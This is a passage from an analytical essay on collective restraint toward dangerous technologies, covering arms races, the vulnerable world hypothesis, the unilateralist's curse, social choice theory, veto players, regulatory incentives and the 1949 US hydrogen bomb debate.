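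The missile race of the late 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting about his factories. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviets had only 4 intercontinental missiles, while the United States had 40. But the United States had more than 1,000 by 1965, so it built most of them after discovering its mistake, and better information alone evidently did not end the race.

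Unlike these models, the one in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) allows a state to hold back. The paper examines when states will deploy a technology before learning how to limit its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state isn't very capable, the lagging state leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader. In those cases, competition doesn't force everyone to build, even without a treaty.

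### Four kinds of vulnerability

A technology could cause disaster in ways other than competition between a few capable rivals, and Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis covers several of them. It holds that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, or something equally bad.

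The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law. No institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, especially where vital security interests are at stake. And people have very diverse motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

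He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, which need different remedies.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology has a hidden flaw, and even well-coordinated developers would have gone ahead | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | More careful study before first use |
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | Very effective preventive policing in every country |
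| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating | Whichever nuclear power strikes first survives | Global governance that can bind states |
| 2b | Vast numbers of people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up to devastation | Global warming is several times worse than it really is | Regulation within countries and agreement between them |

Type 0 covers mistakes. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. Caution helps prevent this kind of mistake, as long as less cautious developers don't go ahead instead. But suppose that scientists in the Second World War had found a 1% chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and had tested it anyway because they feared Germany would build one first. Bostrom would class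 that as type 2a, because rivalry would have driven them to take the risk.

For type 2a, a change of attitude in a few governments could be enough. Bostrom notes that a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the nuclear powers regarded each other the way Finland and Sweden do. Technology can also reduce the incentive to strike first, as it did once both superpowers had missile submarines that could survive an attack.

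Type 1 has little to do with competition. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, there are about 8,000 such people worldwide, and fear of punishment won't stop them. Bostrom thinks that even halving their number might lower the risk by only 5% or 10%, because very few of them could cause a catastrophe with a sufficiently destructive technology. He describes a surveillance system in which everyone wears a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones, and calculates that at $140 per person a year it would cost less than 1% of world output. He accepts that despots could use such a system to protect themselves, and he does not say whether the benefits would outweigh that danger.

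In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković objects that these remedies come too late. He would map the possible paths of technology in advance and leave the dangerous ones unexplored. He compares the map to a car mechanic's mental picture of an engine, but the mechanic's engine already exists. Ćirković also warns that oppressive government may add to the apocalyptic residual, so mass surveillance could make the problem worse. This is plausible, but he illustrates it mainly with a character from a novel.

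Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that civilization-destroying capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear, even under weak government. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands, each grain sealed in a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire until their chemists learned to start one, which would then consume everything. Humanity's survival so far is therefore weak evidence that the next discovery will be safe.

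### When one mistaken party is enough

A harmful project can go ahead even when everyone involved wants the common good. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines groups whose members share that aim but judge differently what serves it. Suppose that a project would do more harm than good, that any of *n* parties could launch it alone, and that each independently has a 0.1 chance of wrongly deciding to proceed. All of them refrain with probability 0.9ⁿ, so at least one proceeds with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 10% for one party, 41% for five and 88% for twenty. Twenty parties would each have to reduce their error rate to about 0.5% to keep the overall probability at 10%.

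This assumes that the parties make their mistakes independently. If they all trust the same expert, they will tend to be wrong together, and extra parties add less risk. The release of rabbits in Australia fits the pattern. Many people could have introduced them, but it took only one optimistic landowner, Thomas Austin, who released them in 1859. Their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

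By the same algebra, good projects are often blocked when any one party has a veto. If each party has a 0.1 chance of wrongly refusing, all of them consent to a good project with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 59% for five parties and only 12% for twenty. Bans can suffer from both problems at once. Suppose twenty well-meaning countries can each build a harmful weapon alone but must all agree to prohibit it. If each country judges wrongly 10% of the time, somebody builds the weapon 88% of the time when there is no ban, and a beneficial ban fails 88% of the time.

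Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in this position should become less willing to act or block alone, by enough to cancel the bias. The parties can do this by sharing their evidence, lowering their own estimates or accepting a group decision. In the example, if five independent parties each have a 0.1 chance of error, a majority vote is wrong less than 1% of the time.

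*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* points out that the unilateralist's curse applies in full only to people who act on their first impressions. A scientist wondering whether to publish a risky paper could reason that her choice matters only if nobody else publishes, and that the others' silence suggests they think it dangerous. But if everyone reasons like this, everyone stays silent whatever they think, and she can no longer infer anything from their silence. In the stable solution, each scientist with a favourable impression publishes only some of the time.

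Suppose fifteen scientists are each deciding whether to publish a paper that could be useful or harmful. Their impressions are right 75% of the time, they start out undecided, and they consider publishing a harmful paper as bad as withholding a useful one. If they act on their impressions, a harmful paper appears about 99% of the time. If they follow the rational strategy, a harmful paper appears about 43% of the time, and a useful one goes unpublished about 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time, so they do much better by consulting each other than by each reasoning carefully alone.

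Real people fall between these two extremes. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary ones with 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to hypothetical scenarios, and members of the public played economic games. Participants often imposed an event that looked only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might know more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, which sometimes stopped them from imposing an event that looked worthwhile. Overall they acted alone too often, but less so when only a few people had the power to act and knew that the stakes were high. Everyone who could act had the same goal by design, so the results concern errors of judgement and don't apply directly to rival governments.

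Stuart Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions already deal with much of the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. He thinks the curse matters most for rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where society has had little chance to build such safeguards. Many of the technologies people now want to ban have all three features.

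Bostrom and colleagues find it "not at all clear" that following their principle of conformity would historically have made the world better, since dissenters began much of what people now call progress. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that successful rebels may be more memorable than failed ones. They also suggest that if earlier societies were too obedient, the unilateralist's curse may have done good by counteracting that obedience.

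*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the doubt much further and argues that a general rule of conformity would hold back progress. It cites Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who championed handwashing. But slaveholders did not share Tubman's aims, so her case falls outside the model. Semmelweis's hospital could have dropped handwashing if it had failed, whereas Australia could not get rid of the rabbits introduced there. The historical objection is strong against a general rule but much weaker against one limited to acts that are dangerous and hard to reverse.

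### What regulators can change

A prisoner's dilemma with fixed scores leaves out regulation, because it assumes that nothing can make building less attractive. In Grace's arms race, a penalty of more than nine units for building would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. With a 50% chance of destruction, a penalty of more than four would be enough, so the penalty needed falls as the perceived danger rises. Nielsen suggests taxing AI companies for the dangers they create for others, on the model of pollution taxes, but rival states would be much harder to penalise than firms.

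Regulators can sometimes reduce the number of parties able to act. In the unilateralist example, licensing five laboratories instead of twenty cuts the chance of a harmful launch from 88% to 41%. Merging teams also lowers the risk in most versions of the race model. Governments can also make capabilities easier to observe, though Emery-Xu and colleagues' results are a reason for caution where a tiny lead would decide the race.

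The vulnerable world hypothesis leaves room for regulation. It predicts disaster for a world that still lacks strong policing and global governance, and it gives no evidence that countries are unable to create them. Type 1 is the hardest case, because penalties don't deter the people who would use the technology to kill, and nobody can limit the number of potential bomb-makers once every household has the ingredients. Even in this case, Bostrom thinks the technology could still require specialised equipment and expertise for several years. During that time, screening the staff of a few laboratories could keep it away from most of the people who would use it to kill.

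## Judging whether a group's preferences add up to a decision

The theory of failed aggregation starts from the fact that a country contains millions of people who disagree, whereas models of competition usually treat each country as a single decision-maker with settled preferences. Its main support comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences or judgments into a group decision. The mathematics is sound, but it supports a much weaker conclusion than that of failed aggregation.

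### Majorities that go in a circle

Suppose that three groups of equal size must choose between letting anyone build a technology, regulating it and banning it.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | Build | Regulate | Ban |
| Moderates | Regulate | Ban | Build |
| Absolutists | Ban | Build | Regulate |

The absolutists most want a ban, but they would rather have no rules than weak ones. They might think that weak rules give the public false confidence and hold back only the most careful firms.

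Two-thirds of the people (enthusiasts and absolutists) prefer building to regulation. Two-thirds (enthusiasts and moderates) prefer regulation to a ban, and two-thirds (moderates and absolutists) prefer a ban to building. Whatever the country chooses, a majority would rather have something else. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

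Whoever sets the order of the votes can then pick the winner. If the first vote is between building and regulation, building wins and then loses to a ban. If it is between regulation and a ban, regulation wins and then loses to building. If it is between a ban and building, the ban wins and then loses to regulation.

If voters look ahead, these results change, but the chair can still get any result by choosing the order of votes. In the first order, voters can see that building would lose the final vote to a ban, whereas regulation would win it. They therefore treat the opening vote as a choice between a ban and regulation, and regulation wins. With voters like these, the three orders lead to regulation, a ban and building respectively.

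Cycles needn't be common. Three voters can rank three options in 216 ways, leaving out ties, and only 12 of these produce a cycle. Christian List explains in *Social Choice Theory* that this share rises with more voters and more options if every combination of rankings is equally likely. But it can be much lower if opinions depart even slightly from that random pattern, as real opinions generally do.

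If cycles were a major obstacle to restraint, governments would sometimes move from a ban to regulation to unrestricted building and back to a ban, even though nobody had changed their mind. Reversals that follow an election or new evidence would not count as cycles. A law that lasts for decades is only weak evidence against a cycle, because the people who control the agenda may never have allowed another vote.

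### What Arrow proved

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem goes beyond majority voting. He asked whether any method could turn individual rankings into a group ranking while meeting five conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of consistent individual rankings.
- It always produces a consistent ranking for the group, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
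- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- There is no dictator, meaning one person whose preferences always prevail.

With three or more options, no method meets all five. Majority voting fails the second.

The political scientist William Riker concluded that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). In a popular commentary, *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Eli Dourado likewise takes Arrow's theorem to mean that there is no "will of the people", at least if such a will has to be rational in the ordinary sense.

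Even if Riker is right, humanity may still be able to decide. Arrow's first condition requires a method to work for every combination of rankings that people might have. The theorem shows that every method meeting the other conditions will fail for some combination, but the people facing a particular decision may not have that combination. List notes that most social choice theorists have moved on from the early pessimistic readings and now study what a group has to give up to get a workable method.

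A society could give up the fourth condition. Suppose that enthusiasts are 40% of the population, moderates 35% and absolutists 25%. Majority preferences still form a cycle. If people vote only for their first choice, building wins with 40%. The Borda count instead gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. For every hundred voters, regulation gets 110 points, building 105 and a ban 85, so regulation wins even though 65% of people prefer building to regulation. The Borda count also rewards tactical voting. If the absolutists pretended that building was their first choice and a ban their second, building would win with 130 points, and they would avoid regulation, which they like least.

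Both rules give a definite answer, but the answers differ. A country that chose its voting rule in advance can still decide, though the losers may fairly complain that another rule would have suited them better.

Another possibility is to use more information. Arrow's methods use only rankings, so a person who expects a technology to kill everyone counts the same as one who expects it to make shopping slightly cheaper. Arrow thought it meaningless to compare the strength of different people's preferences. The economist Amartya Sen disagreed, at least for a planner who wants to judge which outcome is best for society. Strength of preference would matter a good deal for dangerous technologies, where the stakes can differ enormously between people, but there is no agreed way to make these comparisons.

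### Straight choices and middle options

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two options. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only method for such choices that accepts any combination of votes, treats all voters equally, treats both options equally, and responds to changes of mind in the right direction, so that one switched vote breaks a tie.

A country can therefore get a clear answer from a yes-or-no vote on a ban, but somebody has to decide what happens if the ban fails. With three equal groups, a ban wins by two to one if the alternative is free building, and loses by two to one if the alternative is regulation. A campaigner for the ban and an opponent could both truthfully say that most of the public agrees with them.

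In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that no cycle can occur, however many options there are, if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked. When policies are ordered on a line from loosest to strictest, preferences are single-peaked if each voter has a favourite point on the line and likes policies less the further they lie from it in either direction. List gives the example of tax rates, where a libertarian and a socialist want different rates but each dislikes a rate more the further it is from their favourite. Under Black's conditions, the favourite policy of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other, beats every alternative.

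Only the absolutists break this pattern. Their support falls as policy loosens from a ban to regulation, then rises again for free building. If they ranked regulation second, it would be the median winner, beating free building with the votes of moderates and absolutists, and a ban with the votes of enthusiasts and moderates.

Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no other arrangement of the options makes Condorcet's example single-peaked. When preferences over three options on a line are single-peaked, the middle option can't be anybody's last choice, but in this example each option is somebody's last choice.

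A few absolutists do not stop regulation from winning, however. Suppose some of the third who want a ban are absolutists and the rest rank regulation second. Regulation still beats both alternatives unless absolutists make up more than half of that third, or a sixth of the population.

Extreme polarisation doesn't necessarily prevent a decision either. Sen showed that majority cycles can't occur if, among any three options, there is one that nobody ranks first, one that nobody ranks second or one that nobody ranks last. Suppose half of a country's people are absolutists and the other half want to build freely but prefer a ban to regulation. Nobody ranks regulation first, so there is no cycle, and one extra voter on either side would break the tie. Cycles can occur only if some people want a compromise and others consider it the worst result.

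Discussion may help by leading people to see a question along one shared dimension. List reports that results from deliberative polls, in which a sample of citizens discusses an issue before voting, are consistent with this idea, but he says it needs more research.

Real policies also differ in more than one respect, such as how strict the rules are and who enforces them, and Black's result doesn't extend to such cases. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, offer a partial replacement by giving conditions under which no alternative can win 64% of the vote against the average voter's favourite policy. Under those conditions, a country that requires a majority of that size to change a policy can avoid repeatedly replacing and restoring the same policies, although a policy that most people dislike may survive.

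### Majorities for the reasons but against the ban

A group also has to agree on the facts behind a decision, which raises a different problem. Suppose three voters all accept that their country should ban a technology if it is catastrophic and people would obey the ban, but not otherwise.

| Voter | Is the technology catastrophic? | Would people obey a ban? | Ban it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
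| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each voter is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for a ban and a majority rejects the ban. List and Pettit (2002) call this the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. The group bans the technology if it votes on the reasons and follows them to their conclusion, but not if it votes directly on the ban.

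Their theorem covers far more than majority voting. Suppose a method must work whenever each voter's opinions are consistent, treat all voters alike and settle every proposition by the same rule. No such method can guarantee that the group will reach a view on every question, avoid contradicting itself and accept whatever follows from its views.

Voting on the reasons keeps the group consistent, and a court or regulator that has to explain its decisions may prefer it. But List and Pettit describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the guard would work and that the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects one of these points, however, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Voting on the reasons would impose a sacrifice that nobody wanted. People may also disagree about which propositions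 are the reasons. Someone certain that a ban is wrong could take that as a reason to think one of the arguments for it is mistaken.

Groups can also give one person or committee the authority to settle contradictions, or they can require larger majorities. With three connected propositions, requiring more than two-thirds support for each prevents contradictions. In the table, though, each majority view has exactly two-thirds support, so the group would adopt no position on any of them.

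The dilemma is a reason to read opinion polls carefully. Polls could show that most people think a technology is catastrophic and that most think a ban would work, yet most people might still oppose a ban. And a vote against a ban doesn't show that most people think the technology is safe.

### Agendas, vetoes and defaults

Even when preferences are single-peaked, the median voter may not get their preferred policy. The economists Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*, studied a case where only an agenda setter can make proposals. Voters can only accept the proposal or keep the existing policy.

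In a simple example, policies run from 0 (anyone may build) to 10 (a complete ban), and people prefer whatever lies closer to their favourite point. The median voter's favourite is 5. If the existing policy is 3, the median voter will accept anything from 3 to 7, so an agenda setter who wants a complete ban can get 7. If the existing policy is 0, the same setter can get 10, because the median voter dislikes both extremes equally. A setter who is happy with the existing policy can propose nothing.

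Changing a law often takes the consent of several bodies. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, George Tsebelis (2000) defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change existing policy. In Greece, parliament alone can change a law. In the United States, the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president must all agree, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override the president's veto.

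Suppose the existing policy is 0 and two veto players prefer 4 and 8. The first will accept anything up to 8 and the second anything on the scale, so they can agree on rules as strict as 8. Adding a third veto player at 6 makes no difference, because it would accept any change the other two accept. But a third veto player at 1 will accept nothing stricter than 2. If the existing policy were 5, the players at 4 and 8 could not agree on any change, because one would want looser rules and the other stricter ones.

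More veto players, or a greater distance between them, therefore tend to keep policy where it is. Requiring larger majorities has a similar effect. Tsebelis points out that important bills in the US Senate generally need 60 of 100 votes, the number needed to end a filibuster, which blocks a bill by prolonging debate. Absences can raise the bar too. If a rule demands a majority of all members and a third of them are away, a proposal needs three-quarters of those present. The European Community, by contrast, lowered its requirement. After 1987, when its members began to use qualified majorities instead of unanimity, they passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years.

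Tsebelis holds that whether stability is good or bad depends on the existing policy. For a new technology, that policy is whatever the law allows before anyone has decided about the technology. If the law permits building by default, developers may go ahead until the veto players agree to stop them, whereas a law requiring prior approval prohibits building until the veto players agree to allow it.

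If three bodies must all consent to any change, and each independently favours restraint with the same probability, the default can matter more than their opinions.

| Chance that each body favours restraint | Chance of restraint if building is legal by default | Chance of restraint if building needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 49% |
| 50% | 13% | 88% |
| 80% | 51% | 99% |

Bodies that usually agree with each other would narrow these gaps, and if they always agreed the default would make no difference.

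Delay also helps whichever side the default favours. If a legislature argues for three years under a default of permission, firms can spend those years building the technology and finding customers who will oppose a ban. Under a default of prior approval, the same argument keeps the technology off the market, even if it would have done a lot of good. Another weakness of prior approval is that lawmakers have to describe what needs approval before they know what people will invent.

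A default matters less if one body can keep making proposals. In the three-group cycle, a chair who wants regulation but starts from free building can propose a ban first, which wins, and then regulation, which also wins. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under a condition common where many different policies are possible, an agenda setter who can adapt each proposal to the result of the last vote always gets its favourite outcome, whatever the initial default and even if voters look ahead. The result is about a setter facing a legislature, so it gives less reason to discount defaults where several bodies hold vetoes.

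Requiring a special majority for one side departs from May's condition that both options be treated equally. List thinks this can be justified if there is good reason to presume in favour of one option, as courts presume innocence. The legal scholar Sachs similarly asks who should bear the burden of proof for toxic chemicals, and whether scientific uncertainty should count for or against regulation. If the regulator bears the burden, a product is permitted by default whenever the evidence is too thin to prove anything. This is a strong argument for putting the burden on the builder when a technology might do irreversible harm, but a weaker one when mistakes are easy to correct.

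### When many judges make the same mistake

Whether a technology is safe is partly a question of fact, and Condorcet gave a reason to trust large groups with such questions. His jury theorem assumes that each voter is right more than half the time and that voters make mistakes independently. A majority is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75% and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

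Secret ballots can't guarantee independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never speak to each other may still rely on the same evidence, methods or concepts, and so make the same mistakes. Suppose the evidence on a technology is sound 80% of the time and misleading the other 20%. Each expert is right 70% of the time when the evidence is sound, but only 20% of the time when it is misleading. Each expert is then right 60% of the time overall, yet a panel of 101 is right only about 80% of the time. Adding a thousand more experts wouldn't raise that figure, because nearly every large panel reaches the wrong answer when the evidence is misleading.

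Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude in *Jury Theorems* that larger groups can still be more reliable than smaller ones, but that no group becomes infallible. They also discuss a model in which each voter has some chance of copying an opinion leader who is no better informed than anyone else. If voters are right 60% of the time on their own, a copying rate above one-sixth makes a very large group no more reliable than its leader.

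Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that members of many expert panels share a single body of evidence. This is likely to be a serious problem for new and dangerous technologies, because nobody has seen the catastrophe and there may be only a handful of relevant tests. A second panel reading the same test results adds little compared with what a different kind of test could add. Shared evidence also weakens majority voting as a remedy for the unilateralist's curse, because voting works well only if the voters' errors are largely independent.

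The jury theorem also treats wrongly calling a technology safe and wrongly calling it dangerous as equally bad. If the first mistake would be far worse, a panel might reasonably demand more than a bare majority before approving the technology. And the theorem can't settle how much risk is worth taking unless that question has a correct answer.

### What the theory leaves out

Arrow's framework takes the people and the options as given. The decision may also affect foreigners, children and people not yet born, who normally cannot vote. A voting method can treat every voter fairly and still put most of the danger on people outside the electorate.

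The theory also assumes that a group gets the option it chooses, but when a legislature votes for a ban, whether the ban works depends on enforcement. Voters' preferences therefore depend on how well they expect the ban to work. Someone who scores an effective ban at 10, regulation at 6 and a ban that everyone ignores at 0 should prefer a ban to regulation only if they think its chance of working is above 60%. Better inspections could turn a majority for regulation into a majority for a ban without changing anyone's values.

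Even a unanimous decision doesn't bind outsiders. If twenty countries keep a ban and a twenty-first builds the technology anyway, the twenty had no trouble combining their preferences. Their failure to prevent the technology would be evidence for the competition theory or the unilateralist's curse, not for the theory of failed aggregation.

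## Examining how governments and agencies reach a yes or a no

A few officials usually decide whether a government will build, permit or ban a dangerous technology, and voters rarely get a direct say. The theory of institutional failure predicts that these officials will act too late. Political scientists and economists have developed more detailed accounts of how officials decide, some of which predict too much restraint.

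### Choice, routine or bargaining

When a country does something surprising, most people ask what it was trying to achieve. The political scientist Graham Allison called this the rational policy model, because it treats a government as one person who picks the best means to a goal. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) offers two alternatives and explains them through chess. Someone who sees only the moves will assume that one player is trying to win. But several organisations might each be moving their own pieces by a fixed routine, or several players with different aims might be bargaining over every move.

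If routine explains what governments do, the best prediction of what a government will do tomorrow is what its organisations are doing today. Allison writes that the American naval commander at Pearl Harbor had received many signs of a coming Japanese attack, yet on 7 December 1941 the fleet did what it had done the day before. Routine can also produce restraint that nobody chose. In the 1950s, American analysts predicted a large Soviet bomber force that never appeared, and Allison thought it relevant that no organisation in the Soviet military had the job of expanding the bomber force. But once an organisation starts a programme, it tends to continue well after the costs outweigh the benefits.

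If bargaining explains a decision, the result depends on which officials take part and how much power each has, and it may be one none of them wanted.

These accounts call for different evidence. A reasoned choice should leave records of officials comparing the options before they decided. To test for routine, a historian would check what the organisations were already doing. To test for bargaining, the historian would check whether the decision changed when the participants changed.

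In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) object that many of Allison's hypotheses follow only loosely from his assumptions, and that routine and bargaining overlap. They also consider his version of rational choice too simple because it leaves out governments' uncertainty about each other. A government that can't tell whether its rival is building a weapon may reasonably build one that later proves unnecessary, so a mistake doesn't by itself show that a government chose irrationally.

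### Why states want the bomb

In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996), Scott Sagan argued that security is not the only reason states seek nuclear weapons. Leaders may also want a bomb because it helps them or their allies in domestic politics, or because it symbolises a modern and important country. India was one of his examples. China tested its first bomb in 1964, but India did not test a device until 1974, when Indira Gandhi's government was in political trouble at home.

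Each motive suggests a different route to restraint. A state that wants security may hold back if a threat fades or a strong ally promises protection. If domestic politics is the motive, a change of government may end the programme. If the motive is prestige, restraint becomes easier when other countries start to see the weapon as disgraceful.

Other scholars put security first. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, argue that only very powerful states, and weak states without an ironclad guarantee of protection, decide that the bomb is essential to their security. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* accepts that domestic politics and norms matter but argues that security concerns influence both. The motives are hard to separate, since a leader who wants a bomb to win votes will still cite foreign threats. Timing can help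 distinguish them, because a programme driven by security should speed up when the threat grows and slow down when it recedes.

### Controlling a technology early or late

David Collingridge described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, governments could control it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people have invested in it and come to depend on it, so control is slow and expensive. He gave the example of an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads.

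Collingridge's dilemma predicts that governments will show too little restraint when a technology spreads quickly and its harms are slow to appear. But a government that bans something early, on a guess, may lose a useful technology and never find out. Collingridge recommended choices that people can easily reverse, which is good advice for roads and power stations but doesn't help if the first serious accident is a catastrophe.

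Whether the dilemma explains a failure to control a technology depends on what people knew about the harm when they tried to control it, and how hard control would have been at that point. If they knew about the harm early and could have stopped it easily, the dilemma can't explain why they failed.

### Who gains from a rule

According to the public interest theory of regulation, governments make rules to correct market failures, such as pollution and other externalities. The economist George Stigler argued instead, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for instance by using licences to keep out competitors. Economists call this regulatory capture.

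James Q. Wilson argued in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that whether a rule passes depends on who pays and who benefits. Suppose a safety rule would cost ten firms £100 million each and save fifty million people £40 each. The public would gain £2 billion and the firms would lose only £1 billion, but each firm has a strong reason to fight the rule, and hardly anyone will campaign for £40. Wilson thought such rules could still pass if a determined politician or activist took up the cause, often after a scandal or disaster. A rule should pass easily when a few people gain from it and everyone else pays a little. This is a more precise version of the theory of institutional failure, because it specifies which rules will come late.

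Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) added that some rules have both moral and commercial supporters. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for religious reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they made more money when their legal competitors were closed. The Baptists also gave politicians a respectable argument for the bans.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that a small group of specialists can control a policy for decades while the public thinks well of it. If public opinion turns against the policy, opponents take the issue to other committees, courts or agencies, and the policy can change quickly. The regulation of American nuclear power was one of their main examples.

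| Theory | Too little restraint | Too much restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest | Officials underestimate the harm | Officials overestimate the harm |
| Stigler | Builders control their own regulator | Established firms use safety rules to exclude newcomers |
| Wilson | A few builders would pay for a rule that helps everyone slightly | A few people gain from a ban that costs everyone slightly |
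| Yandle | Moral campaigners have no commercial ally | A commercial ally profits from a ban that does little good |
| Baumgartner and Jones | Friendly specialists control policy for years | Strict rules from a sudden reversal outlast the danger |

Some of these predictions are too easy to satisfy. A follower of Stigler can say that the industry captured a lenient regulator and that the largest firms captured a strict one. To test the theory, a researcher would have to identify which firms gain from a rule before finding out which firms asked for it.

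### Why refusing can be safer than approving

Regulators also have careers and reputations to protect. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* suggests that the public blames regulators for approving something harmful, but gives them little credit for approving something good and doesn't hold them responsible for blocking something good. This is an impression from three case studies, and the essay doesn't measure the effect.

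Suppose a regulator gets 1 point of credit for approving a safe product, 10 points of blame for approving a harmful one and nothing for refusing. If *p* is the chance that the product is harmful, the regulator's expected payoff from approval is (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below about 9%. If the public would gain as much from a safe product as it would lose from a harmful one, the regulator should approve any product with a *p* below 50%. It would instead refuse those with a *p* between 9% and 50%, even though the public would gain from them on average. But if a harmful product would do ten times as much damage as a safe one would do good, the 9% threshold would also be the best one for the public.

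This can make restraint very stable once a technology needs approval. Nobody has to win a new vote each year to keep it off the market, and the people who would have benefited may never know what they missed. AI Impacts points out that limits on use also slow the buildup of experience that makes a technology cheaper and safer, which gives regulators less reason to change their minds.

The asymmetry protects much less when building is legal by default. Officials then have to take something away from firms and customers, who will notice and complain, while the people a ban would save can't be identified.

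### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb, which its designers called the "Super", uses an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite a fusion reaction in forms of hydrogen. American scientists began studying the idea in 1942 but did practically no work on it between 1947 and 1949, according to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989). Edward Teller, its most consistent supporter, spent only about two months on it in that period.

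In September 1949 an American aircraft picked up debris from the first Soviet atomic test. The Atomic Energy Commission ran the American nuclear programme, and within weeks one of its five members, Lewis Strauss, called for an effort comparable to the wartime one. The physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez warned Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's atomic energy committee, that the Soviets might already be ahead.

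The commission consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Eight of the nine members met at the end of October. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, and they expected the weapon to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs. All eight opposed an all-out effort to build it, but they also recommended more work on atomic bombs for battlefield use.

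Six members, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. They feared it might become "a weapon of genocide", and they saw a chance to limit war by example. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the Super "necessarily an evil thing", but they proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

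These views were less settled than they looked. Galison and Bernstein quote a letter Oppenheimer wrote nine days before the report, in which he said it would be "folly" to oppose exploring the weapon. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, believed that the committee might well have favoured the Super if Conant had not firmly opposed it.

### Would the Soviets have held back?

Oppenheimer told Alvarez over lunch that the Soviets would build the hydrogen bomb if, and only if, the United States did. The six made a more cautious case in writing. They argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from building the weapon, and that the United States could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its large stock of atomic bombs. On this view, holding back was the better choice whatever the Soviets did.

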